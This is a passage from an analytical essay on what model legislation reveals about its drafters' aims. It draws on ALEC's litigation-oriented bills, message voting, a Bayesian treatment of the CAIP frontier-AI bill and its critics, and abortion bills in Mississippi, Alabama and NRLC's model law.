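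Yingling and Mallinson see several advantages in this route. The group that writes the model chooses the issue and the wording, while states or private parties pay for the litigation. If the group loses, it can redraft the law to avoid the court's objections, as they report ALEC did with Texas legislators after a ruling on voter identification. In return, the group gives up control of the case, although it can still file a brief. They also argue that states risk little, because a state that loses is back where it started. That seems too optimistic, since a defeat can set a precedent that makes later challenges harder.

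To test the theory, they collected 45 state laws enacted from ALEC models between 2005 and 2012, using ALEC Exposed and Jackman's Brookings data. They then searched a legal database for litigation over the parts of state codes that these laws had changed. Eleven of the 45, or 24 per cent, had led to federal litigation. Those eleven laws shaped only five cases:

| Case | Subject of the ALEC model | State laws counted | Result |
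|---|---|---|---|
| *NFIB v. Sebelius* | Freedom from health insurance mandates | 7 | Supreme Court upheld the Affordable Care Act but limited federal power |
| *Arizona v. United States* | Immigration | 1 | Supreme Court struck down three of four disputed provisions |
| *United States v. Alabama* | Immigration | 1 | Court struck down part of the law |
| *Veasey v. Abbott* | Voter identification | 1 | Court ruled against part of the law |
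| *People First of Alabama v. Merrill* | Voter identification | 1 | Court barred the state from enforcing the law as applied |

By the study's count, two of the eleven laws, or 18 per cent, ended in Supreme Court decisions. The Court agrees to hear about 1 per cent of the cases it is asked to review. Yingling and Mallinson present this as a large advantage in access, but two cases are too few to support a rate. The comparison is also uneven, because it compares laws that had already led to federal litigation with every petition the Court receives. The total of eleven is uncertain too, because the text gives seven states in the health insurance case and a table lists eight, which may be why the abstract gives 17 per cent.

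They also compare the 24 per cent with the roughly 3 per cent of bills that Congress enacts. But their sample leaves out every ALEC bill that failed in a state legislature. If only 9 per cent of ALEC bills pass, as Jackman found, then about 2 per cent of those introduced would lead to federal litigation, which is no better than the rate in Congress.

The link between ALEC's model and the health insurance case, which accounts for most of the eleven laws, is weaker than the study implies. Its table lists Florida, Kansas and Ohio among the enacting states. But in a 2011 release, issued when the case was already on appeal, ALEC did not list any of them as having adopted the act, and said Florida would vote on a similar measure in 2012. A business federation was also a plaintiff, so the case could probably have gone ahead without the model.

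The study does not establish that ALEC wrote any of these models to provoke litigation, and leaves that question to later research. ALEC's own statements partly answer it for the health insurance model, the Freedom of Choice in Health Care Act. In *State Legislators Last Line of Defense Against ObamaCare*, issued when only Virginia's and Idaho's legislatures had passed the model as a statute, ALEC said it "fully" expected a constitutional challenge. Later that year, an ALEC official said the act was giving states "the leverage they need" to bring challenges, according to ALEC's *Another step toward victory for Americans* (2010). The Nation's *The Assault on Healthcare Reform* likewise described the bills and the states' lawsuits as parts of one longer-term strategy.

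Virginia's version shows how the aim of supporting a lawsuit shapes a bill's text. The state sued on 23 March 2010, the day the president signed the Affordable Care Act, and its governor signed the state law the next day. The law declared that no resident "shall be required" to have health insurance, but it had no enforcement mechanism. A district judge accepted that the conflict between the two laws gave Virginia standing, the right to bring the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Commonwealth of Virginia v. Sebelius* (2011) and ordered the case dismissed. The court reasoned that, on Virginia's theory, a state could challenge Social Security taxes merely by enacting a law declaring that no resident had to pay them.

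A bill written for litigation needs a clear conflict with existing law more than it needs a workable way to be administered. Its text may be short and absolute where a practical statute would have exceptions and an agency to apply them. Such a bill can be good evidence of what its drafters oppose but give little idea of what they would replace it with.

### A statement of position

Politicians can gain from supporting a bill that has no chance of passing. In *Congress*, first published in 1974, the political scientist David Mayhew (2010) called this position taking, which means publicly stating a judgement on something that political actors care about. "The position itself is the political commodity," he wrote. Voters find it hard to tell which member of Congress was responsible for a law, but they can easily see who supported it, so they often reward politicians for positions more than for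 results. Highton and Rocca (2005) take up this point in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*.

Frances Lee, in *Insecure Majorities*, describes the rise of the message vote, in which a party brings up an idea that its own members support, the other party opposes and nobody expects to become law. Emphasising their differences helps parties court donors and hold voters' attention, according to Democracy Works' *Does Congress promote partisan gridlock?* (2024), which introduces an interview with Lee. The best-known example is the Republican campaign to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which met its sixty-third defeat in 2016 when the House failed to override President Obama's veto of a repeal bill.

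*Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs and Cameron 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain why a legislator would keep trying to pass a bill that cannot pass. The model has two kinds of legislator. "Zealots" share the voter's wish to change a policy, while "slackers" care only about holding office. The voter cannot tell them apart and knows that no bill can pass for now. Each attempt takes *k* in time and effort, holding office is worth *b* to the legislator, and the voter notices the attempts with probability ζ (zeta).

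Suppose the voter starts out sceptical and will re-elect the legislator only after seeing proof of zeal. A slacker who does nothing loses the election and gets 0. A slacker who copies a zealot by making *n* attempts expects ζ*b* − *nk*. Copying stops being worthwhile once *nk* is at least ζ*b*, so a zealot can stand out by making at least

*n* = ζ*b* / *k*

attempts. If office is worth 60, each attempt costs 10 and the voter has an even chance of noticing, the answer is 0.5 × 60 / 10 = 3. Zealots may be willing to pay that price because re-election also gives them a chance to change the policy later. The model predicts more message bills when voters are watching, a primary challenger is strong and a real opportunity to pass the policy seems likely to come.

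In this model, a doomed bill shows voters who would act if they could, so a message bill can be sincere. Casey Burgat, a political scientist whom The Spokesman-Review quoted in June 2024, said that many sponsors of such bills "genuinely want them to become law" while fully understanding that they won't. Former senator Olympia Snowe was harsher, saying that members design these bills to make the other side look bad.

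Advocacy groups have similar incentives, because members and donors cannot easily see how hard a group is working. A complete statute takes more effort than a press release, so it may be a more convincing sign of commitment. Still, the model is not evidence that a message bill contains its author's ideal policy, because in the basic version Gibbs and Cameron assume that the legislator proposes exactly what the voter wants. A group may likewise write what its supporters want, choosing simple, uncompromising provisions that its staff would have softened in a bill they expected to pass.

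### One draft, several purposes

The Freedom of Choice in Health Care Act served at least three of these purposes: it was a template for legislators, a vehicle for litigation, and a statement of opposition to the Affordable Care Act. According to ALEC (2014), legislators in 42 states had introduced it or said they would. ALEC described the act differently to suit the occasion. In a 2011 release, it said the act had helped give several states legal standing. In *Health Care Freedom Makes a Big Impact in 2012* (2012), it told the public that the act protected patients' right to pay directly for medical care.

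Virginia ran into trouble in court because of what an official had told the public. The state argued that its law also regulated private employers and local governments, which would have made it more than a declaration. But at the signing ceremony, the lieutenant governor had said that the law "sent a strong message". The Fourth Circuit quoted that remark and concluded that the law's only apparent function was to declare Virginia's opposition to the federal mandate.

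The emergency health powers act was similarly ambiguous. The Center for Law and the Public's Health's *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001) was labeled "A Draft for Discussion", and the center wrote in its *Transmittal Letter* (2001) that the act was meant to "promote communication" among interested parties. Meanwhile, the federal government was distributing the draft and states were considering whether to enact it. The act was both a discussion draft and a bill that states might adopt, but calling it a discussion draft made it easier to defend.

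A group can describe one draft in several ways without lying. Mayhew quotes a congressman, Edward Roybal, who sometimes gave a patriotic speech and an anti-war speech on the same day and said, "I just approach different people differently." A group can likewise stress ambition to its donors and flexibility to an undecided legislator. It also has a reason not to call a draft an opening bid, because legislators who know that a demand is inflated will discount it. Once the draft attracts criticism, the group has the opposite incentive and can defend itself by saying "it was only a starting point." A group's use of the text is therefore a more reliable guide to its purpose than its own statements.

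### Signs of each purpose

| Purpose | What the group would probably do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Template for enactment | Look for sponsors, adapt the text for each legislature and track enactments | Make no effort to find a sponsor |
| Opening bid | Prepare weaker fallback texts and trade provisions for support | Reject every weaker version |
| Proof of drafting | Publish explanations of each section and correct technical faults | Ignore criticism of how the bill would work |
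| Crisis plan | Keep the text up to date and circulate it soon after a disaster | Let the text go out of date |
| Vehicle for a lawsuit | Plan the litigation during drafting, recruit plaintiffs and file briefs | Remove conflicts with existing law |
| Statement of position | Publicise the bill to members and donors, and time it for elections | Negotiate changes quietly with opponents |

A search for sponsors fits nearly every purpose, since even a message bill needs someone to introduce it. Fallback texts are stronger evidence of an opening bid if the group wrote them before negotiations began, because any group may write a weaker version after a defeat. Litigation planning is easy to recognise when a group announces it, as ALEC did.

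A group's willingness to split its model bill is probably the most informative sign of why it wrote one. A group that wants results should usually accept the passage of one useful part, while a group that wants to display its position may prefer to keep the bill whole and preserve the contrast with its opponents. The parts a group refuses to give up also show its priorities better than the full text does. CAIP's offer to let congressional offices use "part or all" of its bill suggests that it wants results, though a group gives up little by making such an offer until someone accepts it.

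## What a draft can show about its authors' aims

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made the clearest case that CAIP's draft revealed its authors' aims. In *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* (Reason, 2024), he called RAAIA "shocking in its authoritarianism". He wrote that extremists publish manifestos but rarely propose legislation "exposing just how far they're willing to go". He thought RAAIA was such legislation, as was a California bill he criticised in the same article.

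Chilson criticized a narrower group than the headline suggests. The effective altruism movement began with the idea that donors should do the most good they can per dollar. Chilson credited it with bringing pragmatism to philanthropy, and blamed the bills on a "radical E.A. faction" that fears AI will destroy humanity. He did not claim that all effective altruists want what the draft contains, but he wrote that the radicals are prominent in the movement and that the bills' backers have close ties to its funders, so a reader could easily come away with a broader claim than he made. The newsletter From the New World similarly described a 2023 research paper as the work of "EA-affiliated people" who had arrived at authoritarian conclusions.

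### The argument in three premises

To get from CAIP's draft to the aims of the whole AI safety movement, a critic needs three premises:

1. CAIP wants what its draft contains.
2. CAIP stands for the AI safety movement.
3. What CAIP wants is a settled goal, which it would keep pursuing after compromises, defeats and changes of circumstance.

Any one of these could be false while the other two are true. CAIP might have asked for more than it wanted. It might have wanted everything in the draft while most other groups did not. Or it might have written the draft for the conditions of 2024 and dropped it when they changed.

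Chilson's own conclusion depends on less than this, because he wrote about how far the authors were *willing* to go, and a draft is better evidence of willingness than of preference. A group that asks Congress to enact prison terms is presumably willing to see people go to prison, even if it would rather nobody broke the law. CAIP made such a request in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, where Green-Lowe disputed several of Chilson's details but urged Congress to pass the bill swiftly. That supports the first premise, although a group asking for more than it expected to get might have written the same letter.

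The phrase "just how far" is harder to defend because it implies a limit. If its authors were sincere, the draft shows that they would go at least as far as its provisions. They might have gone further if they had thought anyone would listen.

### Four authors of the same draft

"What the authors want" can mean several things. A commenter on a forum post by Leahy and Gabe gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more feasible. Suppose this campaigner also regards anything below $13 as inadequate and expects the legislature to settle on $12. The ideal policy is then $20, the opening bid $15, the minimum demand $13 and the forecast $12, but only the $15 appears in the campaigner's bill.

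The same thing can happen with a draft on frontier AI. Suppose four authors publish identical drafts that rate 6 on a strictness scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a complete ban).

| Author | Ideal policy | Reason for publishing at 6 | Response to an offer of 5 | Response to an offer of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bargainer | 4 | Expects legislators to weaken any draft | Accepts gladly | Opposes it |
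| The plain speaker | 6 | Wants a law at 6 | Accepts, and keeps asking for 6 | Asks for 6 instead |
| The cautious radical | 9 | Fears that nobody would listen to a demand for 9 | Accepts, and keeps asking for more | Supports it |
| The holdout | 6 or higher | Regards 6 as the least that would do | Refuses | Accepts |

A critic who assumes that the draft is its author's ideal policy will be right about the plain speaker, but will overestimate the bargainer's strictness by two points and underestimate the cautious radical's by three. Defenders who call a draft "only an opening bid" assume that its author is the bargainer. They may be right, but nothing in the text makes the bargainer a more likely author than the cautious radical.

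The offers in the table separate some of the authors. Only the holdout refuses a law at 5, and only the bargainer and the plain speaker resist a law at 8. To tell the last two apart, an observer would have to wait until a law at 5 passed and see who asked for 6 the following year. Real bills are harder to place than these because a bill can set harsh penalties but be lenient about whom it covers.

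Cautious radicals plausibly exist in AI safety. Leahy and Gabe, who wanted a halt to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), complained in 2023 about people who privately agreed with them but publicly argued for milder policies. They said these people thought a halt would be good but infeasible, and argued for milder policies in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, but the commenter with the minimum-wage example replied that promoting a second-best policy is not dishonest, provided the person doesn't conceal their real preference elsewhere.

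Their evidence comes from private conversations, and they had a cause to promote, so it can't show how common the practice was. Gabe (Gabriel Alfour) was still making a similar complaint in 2026, when he objected in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most AI policy organisations and think tanks care too much about respectability and the Overton window. Another forum post, *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, describes the practice and criticises people who "say something weaker, something adjacent" in the hope that their real view will become acceptable later.

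A weak bill can arouse suspicion as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, its president, Nate Soares, recalls advising friends who were helping to draft SB 1047, the California bill that Chilson attacked. He wanted the text to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and the need for rules "with teeth". By his account, the bill ended up more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a way to hold back American industry or protect established companies. He thought the bill's mildness was partly to blame, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for much more than annual reports. Chilson, by contrast, thought the same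 bill could have an authoritarian effect similar to RAAIA's.

### How far a draft should change a reader's mind

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a draft should change their view of its authors' aims. The reader starts with a probability for each possible aim (the prior), multiplies it by the chance that a group with that aim would publish such a draft, and divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

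Suppose a group publishes a draft that would require licences for frontier AI, and the reader considers three aims the group might have. The numbers are invented to show the method and are not estimates about CAIP.

| What the group wants | Prior | Chance of publishing a licensing draft | Product | Probability after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Licensing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
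| Transparency rules | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.39. Dividing 0.24 by 0.39 gives about 0.62 for licensing, twice the prior. (The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The draft is strong evidence against the mildest aim, transparency rules, whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.13. It distinguishes licensing from a ban much less clearly. A group that wants licensing is eight times as likely to publish the draft as one that wants transparency rules, but only 1.6 times as likely as one that wants a ban. The probability that the group wants a ban therefore rises slightly, from 0.2 to 0.26, even though the draft does not propose one. A critic could fairly conclude from such a draft that the group probably wants more than disclosure, but would need other evidence to conclude that it secretly wants a ban.

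The purposes of model bills matter here because the results depend on how often groups publish something other than what they want. If opening bids were common, a group that wanted only transparency rules might have a 0.4 chance of publishing a licensing draft, instead of 0.1. Given a licensing draft, the probabilities would then be 0.19 that the group wanted a ban, 0.44 that it wanted licensing and 0.37 that it wanted only transparency rules. A group with no sponsor and no leverage, like CAIP, has little reason to ask for more than it wants, so 0.1 seems more realistic in its case.

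The conclusion also depends on the reader's priors. A critic who is already fairly sure that the group wants a ban might start with priors of 0.6 for a ban, 0.3 for licensing and 0.1 for transparency rules. With the original chances of publication, this critic should end up at 0.55 for a ban and 0.44 for licensing. The draft is slight evidence against a ban, and so no reason to feel more certain of one, because a group that wanted a ban had an even chance of publishing something else.

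Chilson's article quotes MIRI's stated objective of getting major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and that quote belongs in the prior. It is far better evidence of what MIRI wants than any draft could be, but it bears on CAIP only to the extent that the two groups think alike. In a later article, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". Critics of the book don't need to guess at a hidden aim, since MIRI says openly that it wants a shutdown.

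After the governor vetoed SB 1047, one of Soares's friends who had helped write the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid to get its message across. He later acknowledged that they had each read the same events as support for the view they already held, so the events could not show which of them was right. Similarly, a critic who would call a strict draft proof of extremism and a mild one proof of concealment can't learn anything about the authors from either draft.

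### Whether the inference is a category error

Some defenders of a draft might reject any attempt to infer goals from it. They might argue that a bill is a tool for making law, while goals belong to people or groups, so looking for goals in a bill is a category error, however carefully the reader estimates the probabilities.

The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Descartes' myth*, Ryle (1949) imagines a foreigner who visits Oxford or Cambridge, sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. The visitor mistakes the University for another building or institution of the same kind, when it is "just the way in which all that he has already seen is organized". Ryle also describes a man called John Doe who thinks the Average Taxpayer is a fellow citizen and cannot work out why he never meets him in the street.

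A category error is more than a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* contrasts "2 + 2 = 5", which is simply wrong, with "The number two is blue", which seems to go wrong before anyone can check it. Philosophers do not agree on a definition, or even on whether such sentences are meaningless. W.V. Quine attributed the belief that they are meaningless to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". The encyclopedia's *Notes to Category Mistakes* records J.J.C. Smart's objection that Ryle's test produces too many categories, since it would put chairs and tables in different ones. The label is therefore not precise enough to settle an argument by itself.

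The best argument for calling the inference a category error is that drafts can be different kinds of document. A seller who opens a negotiation by asking $500,000 for a house has not asserted that it is worth that much. A law professor who drafts a harsh statute for students to critique has not proposed it. If model bills were like the professor's exercise, anyone who quoted their penalties as their authors' wishes would have mistaken one kind of document for another, however carefully they read the details.

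The argument is stronger when the critic speaks of the movement's goal. "The AI safety movement wants licensing" can be a loose way of saying that most of its groups support licensing, which somebody could check by counting them. But if a critic means that the movement decided on licensing and then had CAIP write it down, the critic is treating the movement as an extra organisation alongside CAIP, MIRI and the rest, as Ryle's visitor took the University for an extra building. The movement has no governing body that could have made such a decision.

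Critics usually treat a draft as evidence of a goal, not as the goal itself. Similarly, an employer infers from a job application that the applicant wants the job. The employer is usually right, though some people apply only to get a pay rise where they already work. "CAIP wants licensing" is an ordinary factual claim that, unlike "The number two is blue", could be true or false. Internal emails, or CAIP's response to a weaker bill, could help to show which.

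Critics can also use Ryle's work to answer the claim that a draft reveals nothing because real aims are private. He was attacking the idea of the mind as a hidden place whose workings nobody else can witness. If his point about the University carries over to goals, a group's goal is largely the pattern in what it does: which bills it drafts, and what it defends, trades away and comes back for. Someone who has read one draft has then seen part of the group's goal, just as a visitor to one college has seen part of the University.

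The critics have the stronger argument about CAIP. CAIP offered its text to congressional offices and asked Congress to enact it, so the draft was a real proposal, unlike the professor's exercise. It therefore supports a fairly strong inference about what CAIP wanted. Critics do make a category error when they equate the draft with the goal, or write as if the whole movement had drafted it.

### Core provisions, boilerplate and numbers

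Even a sincere draft contains clauses its authors care little about, so some provisions are stronger evidence of their aims than others.

A bill's core provisions are those without which it would be a different bill. In its announcement, CAIP named permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text section by section in *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024) and made a similar but longer list of eleven core ideas. He strongly agreed with seven, including precautions and permits for dangerous models, and criminal penalties for people who knowingly defy the rules. He was less sure about emergency powers and broad discretion for the agency. He thought the civil liability provisions probably went too far, but added that this was "the way of model bills". So even a sympathetic reader took part of the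 core to be stricter than a final law would be.

Mowshowitz called most of the remaining disagreement "talking price", meaning that people can accept a principle and still haggle over how strictly to apply it. Thresholds are the clearest case. As LawAI points out in comments on a Californian report, a speed limit of 65 miles an hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary, and legislators need to update such numbers as technology changes. RAAIA would at first have placed an AI system in its second tier, "medium-concern", if its final training run used at least 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Mowshowitz thought the figure should have been higher. It is reasonable to infer that CAIP wanted the amount of computing to trigger oversight, but much less reasonable to infer that CAIP was attached to that particular number.

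The felony penalties in RAAIA ran from 10 to 25 years in prison, according to Mowshowitz, which shows that CAIP wanted severe punishment rather than modest fines. The draft gives no numerical threshold for "extremely high-concern" systems, the category that would face the toughest conditions, and leaves the new agency to define it within a year of enactment. A reader therefore can't tell from the text how close CAIP wanted to come to a ban on the most powerful systems.

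Boilerplate, the standard wording that drafters copy from one bill to the next, is normally very weak evidence of anyone's aims, but it can be hard to recognise. Mowshowitz at first skipped the rulemaking procedures and the severability clause, which covers what happens if a court strikes down part of the law, because he assumed both were standard. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* replied that the rulemaking procedures were "anything but", because the agency could tighten its rules almost at will but would have to make formal findings before it could loosen them. Severability clauses ordinarily keep the rest of a law in force, but CAIP's also directed courts to rewrite an unconstitutional provision so that it reduced security risks as far as the Constitution allowed.

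Departures like these are some of the best evidence in the draft. Standard wording was available, so somebody at CAIP must have had a reason to write something else. Once Congress has rejected a rule, for example, the law bars an agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. One clause in RAAIA would have made a rule count as different if a single threshold or consequence changed by 20 per cent. The 20 per cent figure was surely negotiable, but the clause was meant to help the agency get round a vote of Congress, and that purpose is hard to explain as an accident of drafting. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, wanted the clause removed.

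Chilson's objection to the one-way rulemaking procedure was therefore well founded. The draft gives less support to his claim that funding the agency from fees and fines "demonstrates the backers' disdain for democratic checks and balances". Fee funding is common. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, is funded by charges to the national banks it supervises. An agency that keeps its fines is more unusual and, as Chilson noted, has an incentive to impose them, but a drafter could choose that arrangement simply to avoid asking Congress for money. Chilson went further in an earlier post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that everything in the bill was aimed at creating a "government jobs program for doomers", but no provision in the draft supports that as a motive.

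Supporters can also read too much into a draft. Another LessWrong reader, who wanted a stricter, global version of the bill, wrote that its core goal was "to destroy innovative capacity, in AI, in general". But RAAIA provided for an agency that could grant permits, and it called for a form of under two pages for uses such as fraud detection, weather forecasting and self-driving cars. Those provisions would make little sense if the bill were meant to stop all AI innovation, so the comment is better evidence of that reader's aims than of CAIP's.

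## Earlier drafts compared with what their backers did next

A draft is easier to interpret once its backers have had a chance to act on it. The backers of six well-known American texts have had that chance. The comparison between draft and later action is unusually clear for the three texts that concern abortion. Opponents of abortion had reason to write laws with the courts in mind until June 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion. State legislators could then enact the bans they wanted.

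### Mississippi's 15-week ban

In March 2018 Mississippi banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy, with exceptions for medical emergencies and severe fetal abnormality. The limit looked moderate. Chief Justice Roberts (2022) later noted in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that only a handful of countries allow elective abortion after 20 weeks, and that the rest have settled on a limit of around 12 weeks.

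The text came from Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a Christian legal organisation. ADF's *How ADF Helped Overturn Roe v. Wade* traces the law to a model bill that ADF drafted in 2017. *Roe v. Wade reversed, US Supreme Court upholds MS law* (2022), which ADF published the day Roe was overturned, described its part more modestly, saying only that its attorneys had "helped state lawmakers draft it".

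ADF's lawyers explained the plan in public before the bill passed. On 20 January 2018, two of them spoke at a Washington conference of evangelical opponents of abortion. One, Denise Burke, said ADF had written the legislation and given it to Mississippi lawmakers as the first step in a plan to "eradicate Roe", according to Mississippi Free Press (2021). She said ADF had chosen states with favourable courts and with officials who would defend the law well. Once the 15-week limits were in place, ADF would seek a ban on all abortions except to save the mother's life. Right Wing Watch, a watchdog critical of ADF, published these remarks within days, so neither side could have made them up after the result.

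The bill's backers chose a 15-week limit to draw a lawsuit. Burke said that abortion providers had left most states' 20-week bans unchallenged because they feared a bad ruling, but would be unable to ignore a limit of 15 weeks. "We're kind of basically baiting them," she said. The plan was likely to work in Mississippi. Nobody had sued over the state's 2014 ban on abortion at 20 weeks, because the only clinic there already stopped performing abortions at the 16th week. A 15-week limit affected some of the clinic's patients, though not many, and the clinic sued on the day the governor signed the bill.

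The state was more cautious in court than ADF had been at the conference. When Mississippi asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in June 2020, it wrote that its questions did "not require the Court to overturn" Roe, though it hinted at the possibility in a footnote. After the Court agreed in May 2021 to hear the case, Mississippi asked it to overrule Roe outright. CBS News pointed out that the Court's conservative majority had grown to 6–3 by then, and the clinic's lawyers questioned whether the new request was properly before the Court.

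Roberts called the change of course a "gambit". He would have upheld the 15-week limit and left the wider right to abortion for a later case. His opinion shows that a judge could uphold every word of the law and still keep a right to abortion.

Five justices went further and overturned Roe, so Mississippi no longer needed the moderate law. The state already had a much stricter ban, passed in 2007 to take effect if Roe fell. Mississippi Free Press (2022) reported that the older law would force the clinic to stop providing abortions on 7 July. After four years of litigation, the 15-week limit was therefore the main restriction for about two weeks.

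ADF's draft therefore greatly understated the group's aims. ADF resembles the cautious radical among the four hypothetical authors described earlier, except that it adjusted its demand more to what judges would accept than to what the public would. Anyone who read only the bill would have thought its backers were content with a limit near the end of the first trimester. The lawyers' speeches to supporters and the 2007 statute, both public in 2018, were better evidence of what the backers wanted.

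The Mississippi case doesn't show that a moderate draft is always the first step towards an extreme one. Opponents of the 15-week ban were right about it because they had its drafters' remarks on record. Without those remarks, the same suspicion would have been a guess.

### Alabama's ban without exceptions

A year later, Alabama's legislature passed a near-total abortion ban that applied from the start of pregnancy, with an exception only for serious risks to the woman's health. Doctors who broke it could face up to 99 years in prison. Eric Johnston, a lawyer who led the Alabama Pro-Life Coalition, drafted the bill, and Terri Collins, a Republican state representative, sponsored it.

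The main dispute was over pregnancies from rape or incest. A Senate committee added an exception for them, and the chamber adjourned in disorder when its leaders tried to remove it, according to WGBH (2019). The full Senate rejected the exception a few days later. Collins had argued that the bill needed to be as "clean" as possible for the courts, The Washington Times (2019) reported. Supporters wanted judges to consider whether a fetus is a person with rights, and they thought any exception would weaken that argument, according to BirminghamWatch.

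Collins said she would have written a different law for its own sake. Sell's *Abortion ban may not be final law* quotes her telling a reporter after the ban had passed, "I still like the heartbeat bill," meaning a law that bans many abortions once a heartbeat is detectable. Her explanation is believable because she had sponsored such bills, with exceptions for rape and incest, in several earlier sessions, before she had a harsher one to explain away. She also thought most of the legislature would prefer a heartbeat law.

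Not all of the bill's supporters gave the same reason. Clyde Chambliss, who handled it in the Senate, defended the lack of exceptions on religious grounds, according to Fortune (2019). If he was sincere, the ban was close to what he wanted regardless of the litigation strategy, which only gave him another argument for it.

If Collins was right about her colleagues, the legislature should have added the exceptions once the court case no longer mattered. A federal judge blocked Alabama's ban in 2019, and it never reached the Supreme Court because Mississippi's case got there first. The ban took effect when the Court overturned Roe in June 2022. Collins told Swetlik that she didn't expect lawmakers to consider exceptions before the March 2023 session. The legislature had still not added them by the end of its 2025 session.

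Most legislators may have agreed with Chambliss all along. Or many may have preferred exceptions, as Collins believed, but not strongly enough to vote for what opponents in a Republican primary would call a weaker ban. In either case, tactics were not the only reason the exceptions were missing, because legislators still left them out after the tactical reason was gone. Collins may have told the truth about her own preference, but it was a poor guide to what the legislature would do.

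The Alabama bill shows the risk of defending a harsh clause as temporary. Even when legislators pass a bill for strategic reasons, officials enforce the text as written until the legislature amends or repeals it. Critics who ignored the sponsor's explanation and read the bill itself predicted its effects more accurately than people who trusted her.

### The National Right to Life Committee's model law

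The National Right to Life Committee (NRLC), an anti-abortion organisation with affiliates across the country, published its model law on 15 June 2022, nine days before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. *NRLC Post-Roe Model Abortion Law* (Bopp, Milbank and Maughon, 2022), a 29-page memo, recommended banning all abortions except those needed to prevent the woman's death, with no penalty for the woman herself. NRLC's president, Carol Tobias, called the law a "roadmap" for the movement.

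In the memo, NRLC is unusually open about the difference between what it wanted and what it would accept. It concedes in a footnote that some states may need an exception for rape or incest, and supplies the wording for one. NRLC made clear that it preferred the version without the exception, although having a weaker text ready before any negotiation began would ordinarily suggest that the stricter one was an opening bid.

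#### What the model said about information

The provisions that drew most attention concerned people who help someone get an abortion. Under section 4, aiding an illegal abortion would carry the same felony penalty as performing one. Aiding included:

- giving a pregnant woman information, by telephone, internet or any other medium, about how to get an illegal abortion or perform her own
- running or hosting a website "purposefully directed" at pregnant women in the state that explained how to get an illegal abortion
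- offering the services of an abortion doula, a person who supports a woman through the procedure
- referring someone to an illegal provider.

A prosecutor would have to show that the speaker acted knowingly and knew that the information would be, or was reasonably likely to be, used for such an abortion. Another clause exempted speech that the First Amendment protects.

Opponents read these provisions as censorship. EFF, the digital rights group, wrote that the drafters were making it "a felony to discuss abortions online". An article in Scientific American described the plan as an attempt to control "whether and how we can even discuss" abortion. FIRE, which campaigns for free speech and takes no side on abortion, warned that states were rushing to criminalise talking about it.

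EFF's worry was reasonable, but its wording was too broad, because the draft did not cover an argument about abortion policy or a news report on clinics. A volunteer who told a caller how to order abortion pills would plainly have been at risk, and so would the owner of a website with the same instructions. The free-speech clause gave them limited protection, since they might have to be prosecuted before a court decided whether it applied to them.

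#### The revision, and the bill in South Carolina

NRLC issued a second version on 4 July, less than three weeks after the first. *NRLC Post-Roe Model Abortion Law Version 2* (Bopp, Milbank and Maughon, 2022) limits the website clause to information intended or likely to be used for an unlawful abortion "in this state", so a website that directed women to a legal clinic elsewhere would not be covered. The clause on giving information by telephone or internet has no such limit. Both clauses now refer to the speaker's intent instead of their knowledge, but they keep the words "reasonably likely to be used", so it is hard to tell how much the change would protect anyone.

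In the second version, NRLC dropped a ban on manufacturing abortion drugs but added a requirement that any doctor who performs a life-saving abortion have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital.

In June, before the revision, three Republican state senators in South Carolina introduced S. 1373, which copied the first version's list of prohibited help but changed NRLC's "illegal abortion" to "abortion". The passages that Townhall's *State Lawmakers Introduce Proposal to Prohibit Websites Directing Women to Abortion* quotes from the bill do not distinguish between an abortion that would break the state's law and a lawful one in another state.

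James Bopp, NRLC's general counsel, told The Washington Post that the group had since refined its model and had tried to avoid infringing the First Amendment. ABA Journal's *South Carolina bill would ban internet information on abortions* summarised him as saying that the model now covered unlawful abortions in the state "rather than an abortion generally". That slightly overstates the change, because the June text was already limited to illegal abortions, though it left unclear whether an abortion in a state that allowed it could count as illegal. Critics who quoted the South Carolina bill as NRLC's own words gave NRLC too little credit, because the senators had removed a limit that NRLC had included.

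South Carolina's Republican governor, Henry McMaster, opposed abortion but said that the bill's restrictions on speech were "not going to see the light of day". The bill did not pass. Richard Cash, one of its sponsors, later tried again with a bill that would also have made it illegal to provide information about abortions. It stalled too, according to AM 920 The Answer's *What would have been the most restrictive abortion bill in the US*, and South Carolina Citizens for Life, one of the state's oldest anti-abortion groups, refused to support it because it would have punished women who have abortions. Both versions of NRLC's model had ruled that out. The group's refusal is better evidence than the clause itself that the exemption for women was a settled goal.

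#### The part that became law

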